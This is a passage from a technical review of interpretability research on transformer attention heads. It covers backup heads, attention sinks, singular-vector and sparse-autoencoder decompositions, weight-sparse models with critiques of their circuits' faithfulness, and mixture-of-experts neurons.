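MAPS describes what a head writes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to describe where a head attends, using short Python programs that take only the text as input. They gave a language model examples of a head's strongest attention weights and asked it to write a program that would reproduce them. A program might assign attention from each token to the previous one, for instance, or from a verb to its subject.

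Each program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights at every pair of positions, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head's real weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. In the main text, the best program for each head averaged 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. The appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%), without explanation.

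The best program for a head was rarely the one written for it. In TinyLlama, a program written for another head did better in 99.9% of cases, and the intended programs averaged only 28%. Many heads must therefore have attention patterns similar enough for one generic rule to fit them, and that rule is often the default of attending to the first token.

To test whether the programs were good enough to use, Hayes and colleagues replaced the real attention patterns with them, starting with the best fits. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) rose by as little as 16% on simple children's stories, a loss increase of about 0.15 nats. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting the same heads did more damage than replacing them. In TinyLlama, deletion was no worse than replacement until about a quarter of the heads were gone, so the best-fitting programs there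 mostly described heads that hardly mattered.

None of this work gives a single figure for the share of heads with a tested description. Induction and retrieval heads are usually a few percent of a model's heads. Programs can replace the attention of about a quarter of heads with a moderate drop in model performance, but they don't replace the OV circuits. MAPS, which examines only OV circuits, assigns a pattern to 62% of heads. McDougall and colleagues described both a head's attention and its OV circuit and measured how much of the head's effect their description explains, but very few heads have been studied this way.

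### What the readable heads have in common

The best-understood heads each apply one narrow rule, such as copying a word or promoting the next item in a list, to many different words. They mostly read information that is still close to the tokens or their positions. Their outputs also have fairly direct effects. Copy suppression acts mainly on the logits directly, and induction heads are known to read what previous-token heads write. Token tables work well under these conditions because the embedding is a fair approximation of what the head receives, and the unembedding or the next head's keys show what its output does.

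A recent survey of GPT-2 Small suggests that this isn't only a matter of which heads researchers chose to study. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts each head's average output from the types of token present and the attention the head usually gives them, then ranks all 144 heads by how far their real output departs from this prediction. The ranking isn't based on any particular task, yet its top 20 includes three induction heads and five name movers or their backups. Five others carry information about position. For a given token, 90% to 99% of the variation in their output lies in the directions that encode position. The researchers tentatively labeled four heads that move content such as a document's topic, and couldn't characterize the remaining three.

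Previous-token heads and heads that detect repeated words ranked near the bottom, because on average their output is almost entirely predictable from token types. Adler and colleagues suggest that early heads attach simple labels to every position by a fixed rule, and later heads use those labels to fetch the information needed in the current context. This fits both the induction pair and the name-mover circuit, but it is still a hypothesis based mainly on one small model. The older descriptions of individual heads have held up well here, but the later a head comes in such a chain, the more its attention depends on labels that a table of token pairs doesn't contain.

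Selection still plays some part, since methods built on token tables can find only heads that act on tokens. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, instead selected heads by their effect on a task, regardless of their weights. The search covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked for small groups of heads whose removal harmed one kind of question, such as arithmetic or clock times, more than others. One head in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a good candidate for a "time arithmetic" head. Removing the group of five heads it belonged to badly damaged answers about times, and restoring this one head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also read the type of task from the group's activations.

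If the head carried an instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition question to a subtraction question should make the model add. The move raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but an activation from another subtraction question raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something more general about the prompt. Quirke ran the full test on only about half of the combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer in any. The same technique detected instructions that were already known to be transferable, at least in prompts that left the task open. Other heads or other settings might carry such instructions, but the damage from ablating these heads and the success of a classifier were not enough to show what the heads compute.

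## Attention heads that resist direct reading

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons but only 1,024 attention heads, and a head is a much coarser unit than a neuron. A neuron always writes along one fixed vector, so a single number describes what it did on a given token. A head in GPT-2 Small can write any vector in a 64-dimensional subspace, so it may add unrelated things to the residual stream on different tokens. A neuron's activation depends on the stream at one position, whereas a head's attention depends on pairs of positions and on how each pair's score compares with the others. If a head does several things, there is no smaller built-in unit to study instead, because the coordinates inside the head are arbitrary.

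### Several jobs in one head, one job in several heads

About 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two different things, according to Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer and read the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads.

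This is an indirect way to count. Ten features are a small sample, whether they are "closely related" is a judgement, and an SAE can split one broad pattern into features that look unrelated. But Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case without the SAE. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed to both copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and complete the random-looking ends of web addresses. On test sets for each task, ablating this head changed the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

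Several heads can also share one role. In the four-layer Goodfire model, several heads in one layer seem to attend to the previous token. One of them puts about 60% of its attention there, so a researcher could easily mistake it for the only previous-token head. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism in Pythia-160M for repeating the word "you" that was split almost equally between two heads in layer 5. Someone who studied either head alone would see about half of the mechanism, mixed with whatever else that head does.

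### Backup heads

Ablating a head can make it look unimportant because other heads take over its function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small. The model normally gives the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and ablating all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the missing effect. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

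Backups are hard to find because they may do nothing while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant head in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. No score based on those three things could tell the two apart. Their own method measures each head's effect twice, before and after ablating a known set of heads $S$:

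$$\text{growth}_u=\mathcal{E}\big(z_{S}-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits, its subscript lists the ablated heads, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. A backup head whose effect rises from 0.1 to 2 scores 1.9, while a head whose effect stays at 2 scores 0, however important it is.

This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. When the researchers first ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method therefore finds backups for these particular name movers, rather than heads that respond to any damage. However, it still ranks other heads among the top candidates, with an average precision of 0.56 (1 is perfect), and it requires researchers to know the name movers already.

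Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, in several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token.

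Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalization alone. Suppose the correct logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head also makes the final stream slightly shorter. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, which might scale every logit up by 2%. The correct logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head has changed. Zero ablation can alter the scale so much that the correct logit rises. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a head does little.

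### The first token, and signals from earlier heads

Attention patterns can mislead as well. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats attending to it as a way for a head to do nothing, since the head's attention weights must sum to one.

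Many heads look alike on average because they attend mostly to the first token. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to "Mary". Suppose also that, before weighting by attention, the vector it writes has length 0.1 for the first token and 10 for "Mary". After weighting, the lengths are 0.09 and 1, so nearly all of the head's effect comes from "Mary". To learn what such a head does, one has to find text on which it attends more to other tokens.

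Researchers can't simply ignore the sink either. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that many heads specializing in the first token are largely redundant, but that removing the token itself can seriously harm a model. Giving the model a separate parameter to absorb spare attention doesn't fully solve the problem. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that the first token can still attract substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a parameter. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the same for some heads in a test model.

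Later heads pose a different problem because they increasingly read what earlier heads wrote. An induction head, for example, looks for what a previous-token head wrote, which an ordinary token table does not contain. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that models pass such information through small subspaces of the residual stream. They could predict known connections between heads from the weights alone.

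Researchers can know that two heads are connected without knowing what information passes between them. In the "Mary and John" circuit, for instance, Wang and colleagues couldn't say what form the signal about the repeated name's position takes.

### Splitting a head by its singular vectors

Singular-vector decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones. Applied to a head's QK product, it splits the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ into separate tests:

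$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

Each term is large only if the current position contains the direction $u_k$ and the earlier one contains $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms. The decomposition needs no training and is exact if you keep all the terms. But it always makes the $u_k$ perpendicular to each other, and likewise the $v_k$, even if the model's features are not.

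Suppose a head matches two pairs of query and key features with equal strength, and that the two query features are 60 degrees apart, as are the two key features. The singular vectors of the head's query-key matrix then lie along the sum and the difference of the features, so none of them matches a feature. If the two query features were perpendicular, and the two key features were too, the singular values would be equal, and the decomposition could return either the features or mixtures of them.

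Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the method finds the right directions. They prove that if a head detects only one pair of features, and all the features are spread evenly in every direction, the top singular vectors match that pair exactly. They also trained a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, in which a head had to detect 20 pairs, and the singular vectors matched all of them. During training, the features the head used became perpendicular to the others. However, each pair had a different target strength, so this experiment did not test pairs of equal strength.

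Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the others. In the Pythia-160M heads that handle the "Mary and John" task, one to four terms were typically enough to reach that difference. This count can be too low because terms can be negative. With terms of 3, 2, −2 and −2, the total is 1, and the first term alone exceeds it. But a separate measure of sparsity that ignores sign also improved during training, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors. The pattern was much weaker in some heads. The most important terms often had the smallest $\sigma_k$, so keeping only those with the largest $\sigma_k$ could discard them.

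In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked how many singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They decomposed both the heads and the MLP weights and trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible without changing the predictions.

| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, whole model → masked model | Exact match with the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 9% | 79% → 70% | 77% |
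| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3% | 77% → 75% | 86% |
| Choosing a larger number | 5% | not given | 33% |

The pronoun result is good, but on the number task the masked model matched the original only a third of the time. The learned masks did better than masks that kept the largest directions or random ones. A comparison with keeping whole heads would have been more useful, because it would show whether splitting heads helps.

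Ahmad and colleagues also examined directions within one name mover, head 6 in layer 9. One direction separates names (average activation +3.52) from actions such as "went" (−4.44). Another responds to names, usually most strongly at their first mention, and a third responds almost only to the first token of the text. These patterns are not visible in the raw head. Ahmad and colleagues describe the three directions as independent functions, but all three could also be parts of a single function that finds a name to copy and attends to the first token when there is none.

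Neuron tracing holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did. Singular vectors also help here. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can measure how much each earlier component contributes along $u_k$ and $v_k$. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* builds its circuits from this decomposition. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) adds the OV product and treats each head as a set of channels that open when two tokens match the corresponding singular vectors. It uses these channels to describe heads automatically.

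### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the output matrix mixes them. Each feature's direction therefore divides into one piece per head, and the length of each piece shows how much that head contributes to the feature. One head or several can contribute to a feature.

These SAEs explained the signal that had puzzled Wang and colleagues. Three features in layer 5 mattered at the second mention of the repeated name, and they seemed to track whether its first mention came before or after the word "and". To check this without the SAE, the researchers changed the names and added filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". When they inserted the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 from these altered prompts, 93% of the model's preference for the right name remained.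 When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

The SAE features also revealed a difference between two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. One mostly acts when at least two consecutive tokens repeat. In real examples of such repetition, breaking the match after one token lowered this head's average attention to the predicted token from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's average was still 0.43. Both discoveries held up in tests on the original model, which is the strongest argument for using the SAEs as a source of hypotheses.

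The SAEs are less reliable as a replacement for the layer. Depending on the layer and model, their reconstructions recovered between 75% and 99% of the loss that zero-ablating the layer would cause. The researchers judged about 80% of a sample of GPT-2 Small's features to be interpretable, but did not rate whole heads by the same procedure. The SAEs also explain only a layer's output, not its QK circuits.

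### Explaining scores by pairs of features

An SAE on the residual stream can be applied to the QK circuit too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) replaces the stream at both positions with sums of features, which turns the attention score into a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(x_i)\,f_b(x_j)\,(q_a\cdot k_b)+\text{bias terms}.$$

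Here $q_a$ is the query that feature $a$ produces in this head, and $k_b$ is the key that feature $b$ produces. A single pair might be "this is a verb" and "that is a plural noun", which is far easier to understand than a table of tokens. But with 50 active features at each position, one score involves 2,500 pairs. Errors also multiply, because the dictionary approximates the vectors at both positions. If it captured only 90% of each vector's length, the score would be 81% of its true value. The formula divides up a score, but does not by itself show that the model treats the pairs as separate.

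*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the small subspaces that carry particular properties, such as an item's place in an order or the word itself, instead of using a general dictionary. It then measures how much of the attention score those properties leave unexplained. This remainder is useful, but someone must choose the properties first, and if their subspaces overlap, the share attributed to each depends on which property one removes first.

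### Low-rank sparse attention

He et al. replaced each attention layer with a much larger set of artificial heads. Each artificial head writes along a single direction, as a neuron does, and only a few are active on each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 artificial heads replace the 12 original heads in a layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 original heads in a layer, with 128 active at a time.

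Some of the units are much more specific than any known head. When Llama reads "36+62=", three units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Other units attend from every later token in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency.

The researchers also traced the Pythia units back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the remaining quarter from three or more. In the main text, they report that about 25% are spread across multiple heads, perhaps counting only that last group. They assigned a unit to one head only if that head supplied more than 90% of it, so some units assigned to two heads may still come mostly from one.

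This method also adds error, leaving about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. In an automated test of how well descriptions predict a unit's behaviour, the method did better than an SAE in six comparisons, worse in three and about equally well in 15. The test did not include the original heads, so it doesn't show how much easier the new units are to describe.

The units are finer than heads only in what they write. Making their QK circuits smaller than the original ones made the results much worse, so He and colleagues kept the circuits at full size and had groups of units share them. He and colleagues suggest that some attention may need many dimensions, since an induction head must match any of a large number of tokens. In another test, they fixed the QK weights at those of the original heads, and the unexplained share rose from 11.2% to 12.4%. They take this as a sign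 that their units learn something the original QK circuits lack, but the rise is small, and the original heads' attention patterns seem to work nearly as well as the learned ones.

### Decomposing the weights instead

Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* takes apart a model's weight matrices, not its activations. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

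$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Unlike singular vectors, the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. A second network learns which pieces matter on each token. Training favors using few pieces and requires the model to keep working when the others are turned down in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This is meant to prevent pieces that give the right output only because they happen to cancel.

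The researchers applied this to their four-layer model, which has 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. About 10,000 pieces were in use across the 24 matrices, and about 205 of them mattered on an average token. The table shows the model's loss and how much of its original training it had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
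| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the pieces are a nearly perfect copy, but the short list a person would read predicts text about as well as the model did after a tenth of its training. The safeguard against cancellation is also limited. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 with 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 25 with 160 steps.

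The attention pieces show patterns that are hidden in the raw heads. In layer 1, one query piece is important on almost every token. It directs attention to recent tokens when paired with one key piece, and to punctuation and line breaks when paired with another. Both pairs act across several heads, at distances that vary by head. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it. A rarer query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there", though sometimes to an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence.

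Most query and key pieces have weights in every head of the layer, but the method may encourage this. It decomposes the matrices of all six heads together and penalizes the number of pieces in use, so one piece that covers six heads is penalized less than six separate ones. The ablation shows that the heads share a query direction, but each head could still use it for a different purpose. The new method does better than transcoders under standard training, but the paper makes that comparison only for the MLP layers. For attention, the paper includes detailed examples but no comparable test against whole heads or their singular vectors.

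### Why the case for neurons does not carry over

The recent argument for reading neurons directly relies on their privileged basis, and many transcoder features duplicate single neurons. But an artificial attention unit that comes from a single head matches only one of the many directions in which that head can write, and the architecture doesn't privilege that direction over the others.

Researchers can also ignore most neurons on a given token, but every head in a layer writes something at every position. A head comes closest to switching off when it attends to the first token, and even then the model may still depend on its output.

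The available counts also suggest that single roles are less common among heads than among neurons, though the counts aren't directly comparable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in one model have one main job, while Kissane and colleagues found that only about 10% of heads seemed to have a single role. Cammarata allows a neuron to have small offshoots, but Kissane and colleagues required all ten features to be closely related, so a head with one main job and a few minor ones could fail their test.

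Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits for verb agreement don't settle the question either, since they worked only with the attention heads left running.

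## Models built so that their parts are easier to read

Ordinary training optimizes a model for predicting text, whether or not people can read its parts. In Cammarata's retrained image model, a nearly unreadable layer became readable at the same size, which suggests that design choices can make a model easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI pursued this goal directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections for a person to follow.

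### Forcing most weights to zero

The models use a modified GPT-2 design, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over roughly the first half of training. A zeroed weight can come back if the next step makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a component reads or writes.

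These rules give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in ordinary (dense) models. A neuron with the weight vector $(1,0)$ reads one coordinate. If we rotate the stream and the weights by 45 degrees, the vector becomes $(0.71,0.71)$, which needs two nonzero weights instead of one. The coordinates of a head's queries, keys and values are privileged for the same reason. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single coordinate stands for, even where that question has no good answer in a dense model. Gao and colleagues call these coordinates channels.

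### A circuit with nine connections

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Every node gets an on/off switch that applies to all prompts and all tokens. Switching a node off replaces its value with its average over the training text (mean ablation). An optimizer adjusts the switches to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. A switch has no useful slope, so the optimizer uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

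In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so opening marks always get the highest attention scores. If the score is 6 at the mark and 0 at 19 other tokens, the softmax gives the mark about 96% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.96 or −0.96 at the last position, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

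The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, so 32 of them play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning throughout the training text, but others do not.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer, which suggests that a long nested list could fool the model into treating it as flat. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, but two in 60 tokens give only 0.03. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

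### The size of the circuits and the cost of training

At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's, on average over the tasks. Part of that gap may come from measuring circuit size by counting edges. If 100 nodes could each connect to 100 others, a dense model would have 10,000 edges between them, while a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would have about ten, but a person would have the same number of nodes to interpret in both.

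Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The computation required is an even larger obstacle. Training and running the sparse models both take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as they do for dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save them little work. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way, but they hope to reach about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

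### Do the circuits describe the model?

In February 2026, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. There were three tasks:

- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- Two names: continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person.
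- Questions: end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The sparse models again had smaller circuits on the first two tasks, this time counted in nodes, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on counting edges. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they did not show how the original model worked.

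First, pruning could find a good circuit for a nonsense task, though it shouldn't find one for something the model doesn't do. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and about 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about ten, so the method does find real behaviour more easily.

Second, a circuit could leave out an important attention pattern. One head attended strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were close to zero except at names.

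Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned model. One node's activation at the end of the sentence indicated the gender of the first name, and the node adjusted the pronoun to match. In the original model, its activation there didn't depend on the first name.

The fourth sign came from prompts slightly different from those used for pruning. Drori pruned the model for the two-name task on sentences in which the names had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on these sentences by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only the wrong rule.

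Normalization helps explain how so few nodes can perform so well. Suppose 50 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, in a stream of length 10. Their total of 5 is half the stream's length. If pruning keeps five of those nodes and shrinks the stream to length 1, their total of 0.5 is again half the length, and normalization scales it up to the same size as before. When Drori held the normalization at its original scale, the circuits became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

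Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The criticism applies less directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set the pruned nodes to zero instead of their average values. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits.

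Gao and colleagues checked that ablating a circuit's nodes ruins the full model's performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but a node that changes its role under pruning could pass this test too. The result on long lists is better evidence, because the circuit correctly predicted a surprising failure of the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues accept that setting nodes to their average values is an imperfect test, and say their circuits fail a stricter one that gives the irrelevant nodes values from other texts.

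Another commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't rely on their errors cancelling out. Goodfire's weight decomposition uses a similar safeguard. The commenter also suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has the same problem. The problem is probably smaller in the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, who chose neurons by attribution in the whole model rather than searching for a set that gives the right answer after ablation. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for much the same reason. Running the nonsense task on neuron circuits would help test whether they have this problem.

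### Reading single weights

Researchers can also test sparse models without pruning them to a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a large sample of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to pick out those places, for example by checking whether the current token is *import* or *from*.

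To score the function, they restored the weight only where the function applied, and then only where it didn't. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the function applies reduces that rise to 0.0001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. A weight passed if restoring it where the function applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the function applied to no more than half of all tokens.

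| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions can test only for nearby tokens, so a weight with a clear but more abstract role would fail.

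This is good evidence that sparse training changes the model itself, since Drori's objections to pruning don't apply. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to dense models, because their effects are spread over so many weights that removing one barely changes the loss, which leaves little to describe. A dense neuron could have a clear role even if none of its thousands of weights did.

Individual weights can also show detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

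### Gates and experts

Developers choose most features of a model for speed and accuracy, but some of these choices may make neurons more selective as a side effect. (Elhage and colleagues had designed an activation function for this purpose in 2022, the softmax linear unit, which raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60% but may have made other features harder to find.)

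Gating could have this effect because a gated neuron fires strongly only when two inputs are both large. If each input is independently large on 10% of tokens, both are large on 1%. But the neuron's positive and negative activations often have different uses, so gating may make each more selective without giving the whole neuron a single meaning.

The evidence for this is weak. Cammarata's estimate is higher for Qwen3-32B, which has gates, than for GPT-2 XL, which has none, but the models also differ in size, age and training data. A proper test would require training two models that differ only in whether they have gates.

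Selecting a few neurons may matter more than the form of each neuron. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrank each expert of a mixture-of-experts model to a single neuron and had the model select a tiny fraction of them. Removing the nonlinearity usually applied inside the experts was key to improving both efficiency and interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model trained to keep only its strongest units. Given descriptions of 100 of this model's neurons, a language model judged whether they fired on new examples and was right 86.6% of the time. This is a relative improvement of 43% over a dense model with the same loss, whose score was therefore about 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

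Ordinary mixture-of-experts models are selective in a similar way. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* points out that their layers can be rewritten as a single very wide MLP in which most neurons are off. With 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each and eight experts in use, 56,000 of the 64,000 neurons are off for each token. The model can therefore have many specialized neurons while computing only a fraction of them at a time.

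Herbst and colleagues found that expert neurons are less polysemantic than dense ones. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and programming languages. A mixture-of-experts model from the OLMo family with 1 billion active parameters did better than a dense one with 7 billion, so the number of active parameters can't explain the result. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

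However, two features of the method favour experts. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer, and in mixture models also from any expert, so those models had more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. They had balanced the examples before this filtering, but the filtered set could be unbalanced. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, always answering "yes" gives an F1 score (their measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set.

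Such sorting can matter a great deal. In the two mixture models that inneratom-ai checked, grouping the tokens with k-means made expert neurons look almost as selective as the router's own sorting did. (A neuron counted as selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens.)

This weakens the claim that training with experts makes neurons' own weights more specific. A neuron's label may also depend on the router, so it may be wrong when unusual text causes the router to send the expert new kinds of input.

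### What carries over to dense models

A sparse model and a dense one can give the same answers by different methods, so a circuit found in one only suggests how the other might work. Gao and colleagues offer two pieces of indirect evidence that the methods are similar. Both kinds of model predict largely the same tokens poorly, and both fail on long nested lists. These similarities could also come from the training data or from the design the models share.

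For a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, which changed whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same information, though not that it uses the same circuit. Each bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the method reintroduces the need for a second trained model.

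Removing weights from a finished model takes much less compute than training a sparse one from the start, but it may not make the model easier to read. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image transformer and looked for the nodes needed to recognize each of 100 classes. The original model needed 15.0% of its nodes on average. When Zhang compared equally faithful circuits and prevented normalization from amplifying the remaining nodes, the main pruned models needed 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. When normalization could amplify those nodes, the pruned circuits looked smaller, which supports Drori's explanation. These models were far less sparse than OpenAI's and weren't trained to be sparse from the start, so the result doesn't contradict the findings for language models.

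*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates each weight matrix of a dense model as the product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$. Each unit between the two sparse matrices reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Fitting these units took less than 1% of the data that a transcoder needed for the same accuracy, and the resulting circuits usually had fewer edges. The method worked on one MLP matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model and, after some further training, on all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once.

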